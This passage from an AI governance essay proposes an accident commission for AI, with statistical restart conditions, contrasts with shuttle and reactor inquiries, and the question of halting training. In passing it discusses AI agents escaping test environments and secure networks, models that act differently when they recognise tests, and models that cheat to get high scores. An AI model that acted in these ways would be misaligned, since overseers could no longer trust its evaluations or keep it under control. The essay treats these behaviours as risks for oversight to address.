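More than one company may be at fault in an AI accident. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a "many-hands problem", in which one company trains the model, another builds an agent with it and a third deploys the agent. The commission's mandate should cover all of them.

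### A restart condition in numbers

Some researchers doubt that outsiders can verify much yet. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not make standardised safety claims that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute, and that nobody has settled how to measure whether an AI system would try to escape human control. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a solution in which developers make specific claims that evaluators then try to verify or falsify. One claim Apollo will test at OpenAI is that models have not tried to subvert their developers during internal use.

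OpenAI says these assessments complement its own safety cases, a kind of document that North Sea oil operators must also write. A commission could require a safety case before a halted training run resumed, and ask outsiders to test its main claims.

Suppose one claim is that agents no longer break out of their test environment, and the panel will accept a failure rate of at most one in 1,000 runs. If the true rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit on p is the rate at which this chance drops to 5 per cent, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so the limit is about 3/n.

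The company would therefore need about 3,000 runs without a failure. If one run failed, the company would need about 4,700 runs in total, with no other failures.

A failure rate of one in 1,000 may still be too high. About 1,200 agents were on the message board in July. The table shows the probability that at least one of 1,200 agents would fail if the true rate were at the upper limit and each agent failed independently.

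| Clean runs | Upper limit on the failure rate | Chance of at least one failure among 1,200 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | Almost certain |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 70 per cent |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 11 per cent |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 per cent |

The panel would also have to count every attempt at the test. A system that fails on average once in 1,000 runs has a 5 per cent chance of completing 3,000 runs without a failure. A company that could take the test ten times and report only its best result would have a 40 per cent chance of reporting no failures.

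The calculation fails if models can recognise a test, because the runs then show only how they behave in tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often "metagame", or think about what a test is looking for. They obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, so the tests made them look worse than they were. Other models could instead behave better when they suspect a test, and a panel would then approve a restart on misleading evidence. OpenAI also found that models with better test scores tended to do better in real use, so such tests are still useful for comparing models, but they are less reliable as proof that a failure rate is below a fixed limit.

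The calculation also fails if agents act in groups. Suppose the 3,000 runs came from three groups of 1,000 agents, with one message board per group. One agent's discovery could spread through its whole group, so the panel might have only three independent results. With n = 3, the exact formula gives an upper limit of 63 per cent on the rate at which groups break out. To show that fewer than one group in 1,000 breaks out, the company would have to run about 3,000 groups, or three million agents.

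Even a valid result would apply only to the system the panel tested. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse automatically once their main assumptions no longer hold, and permission to restart should likewise lapse when a company changes the model or its safeguards. Outsiders should also check the repairs, which METR and Redwood had not done when they published their pilot review.

Somebody must then be able to refuse the restart. Apollo Research warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings carry little weight in a company's decisions. A commission has no power to refuse a restart, so a regulator would need it. The FRONTIER Act's emergency authority might provide it. A critic quoted by thezvi says that a draft bill Anthropic shared with Congress appears to set a very high bar for the government to block a company's systems.

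### Where the comparison with shuttles and reactors fails

Writers on AI policy often borrow from nuclear history. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that do so, and lists the usual objections: AI has uses throughout the economy, is hard to detect and is changing fast. She concludes that the comparison can still be useful, partly because it shows which policies would not carry over. The same is true of comparisons with nuclear accident commissions, and four differences affect the design of one for AI.

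NASA had no competitor ready to fly while the shuttle was grounded. An AI company that halts its work may lose customers and researchers to companies that carry on, so its managers have a strong reason to restart early. The NRC avoided this problem in 1979 because its pause applied to every new reactor. If the fault an AI commission finds could exist at several companies, as the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic suggest, the commission's restart conditions should apply to all of them.

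NASA knew where every shuttle was, but nobody can recall an AI model once a company has released it for anyone to download. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 ways of controlling AI models in use. The basic technology for 15 of them is already in commercial use, but he found them ready only where the organisation running the model cooperated and users had limited skills. None was adequate against a capable government that wanted to get around it. Users can also remove a model's built-in controls by training it further, although controls on the platform that runs it may survive. A commission's recommendations can therefore do much more about a model the company still holds than about one it has released.

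**Dangerous findings.** An explanation of how an O-ring fails in the cold is safe to publish, but a precise account of how agents escaped from a secure network could help somebody repeat the attack. Anthropic gives this reason, along with commercial sensitivity, for not publishing all its safety evidence. A commission should withhold working instructions for an attack, but it should withhold a trade secret only if the public can understand the cause of the accident without it. Some of the nuclear policy historians Hatz reviews argue that secrecy can damage deliberation and the trust that cooperation needs.

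An AI accident commission would need to work quickly. Anthropic estimated in June 2026 that the length of the tasks AI systems can complete was doubling roughly every four months. The shuttle was grounded for 32 months after Challenger. Eight doublings in that time would make the tasks 256 times as long, so a system that could do an hour's work at the start could do more than six weeks' work by the end. According to thezvi, METR's study of Anthropic found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times.

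Halting only one company would leave it eight doublings behind its rivals. Halting them all would prevent most of those doublings, which would be extremely expensive. Either way, the pressure to end a long halt would be far greater than it was for NASA. An inquiry of seven months, like those on Three Mile Island and Columbia, would span nearly two doublings, and its report might describe models that the companies had already replaced. The panel should therefore issue urgent recommendations within weeks, as the NTSB does, and take longer to investigate the organisational causes.

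### Whether the panel may ask if the work should continue

An AI commission might have more reason than the three American ones to ask whether work should continue, because the cause could lie in how the whole industry trains its models. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board but was speaking for himself, argues that current training produces models that seek high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. Punishing them sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly, and he thinks no fix is dependable yet. He would probably slow development now, so that companies and governments have the means to stop it later.

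If a commission's evidence showed that the problem went beyond one company, a mandate limited to that company's mistakes would force it to leave out its most important conclusion. If nobody is assigned to ask whether the work should continue, it will continue by default.

There are good arguments against giving the panel this job. Being able to reconstruct an attack gives members no special authority to weigh AI's risks against its benefits, and voters cannot remove them. One accident may say little about a whole industry, as Haggerty and Pigford argued in 1979. Tama found that panels with narrow mandates had more influence, and the Kemeny Commission's failed votes on construction permits show how easily this question can split a panel. The science is also weak. Christiano thinks that building AI as fast and as easily as possible would carry roughly an even chance of an AI takeover, but no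 commission could check such an estimate with the methods Cotra describes.

These arguments are stronger against letting the panel decide whether training should continue than against letting it examine the question. Its charge could require it to report whether the fault is specific to one company, whether a tested repair exists, and what would have to be true for training to continue safely. It could then set out the choices, including a halt, without having to agree on one. The law creating the panel could require Congress to hold a recorded vote on those choices by a fixed date, though members might well vote to continue training.
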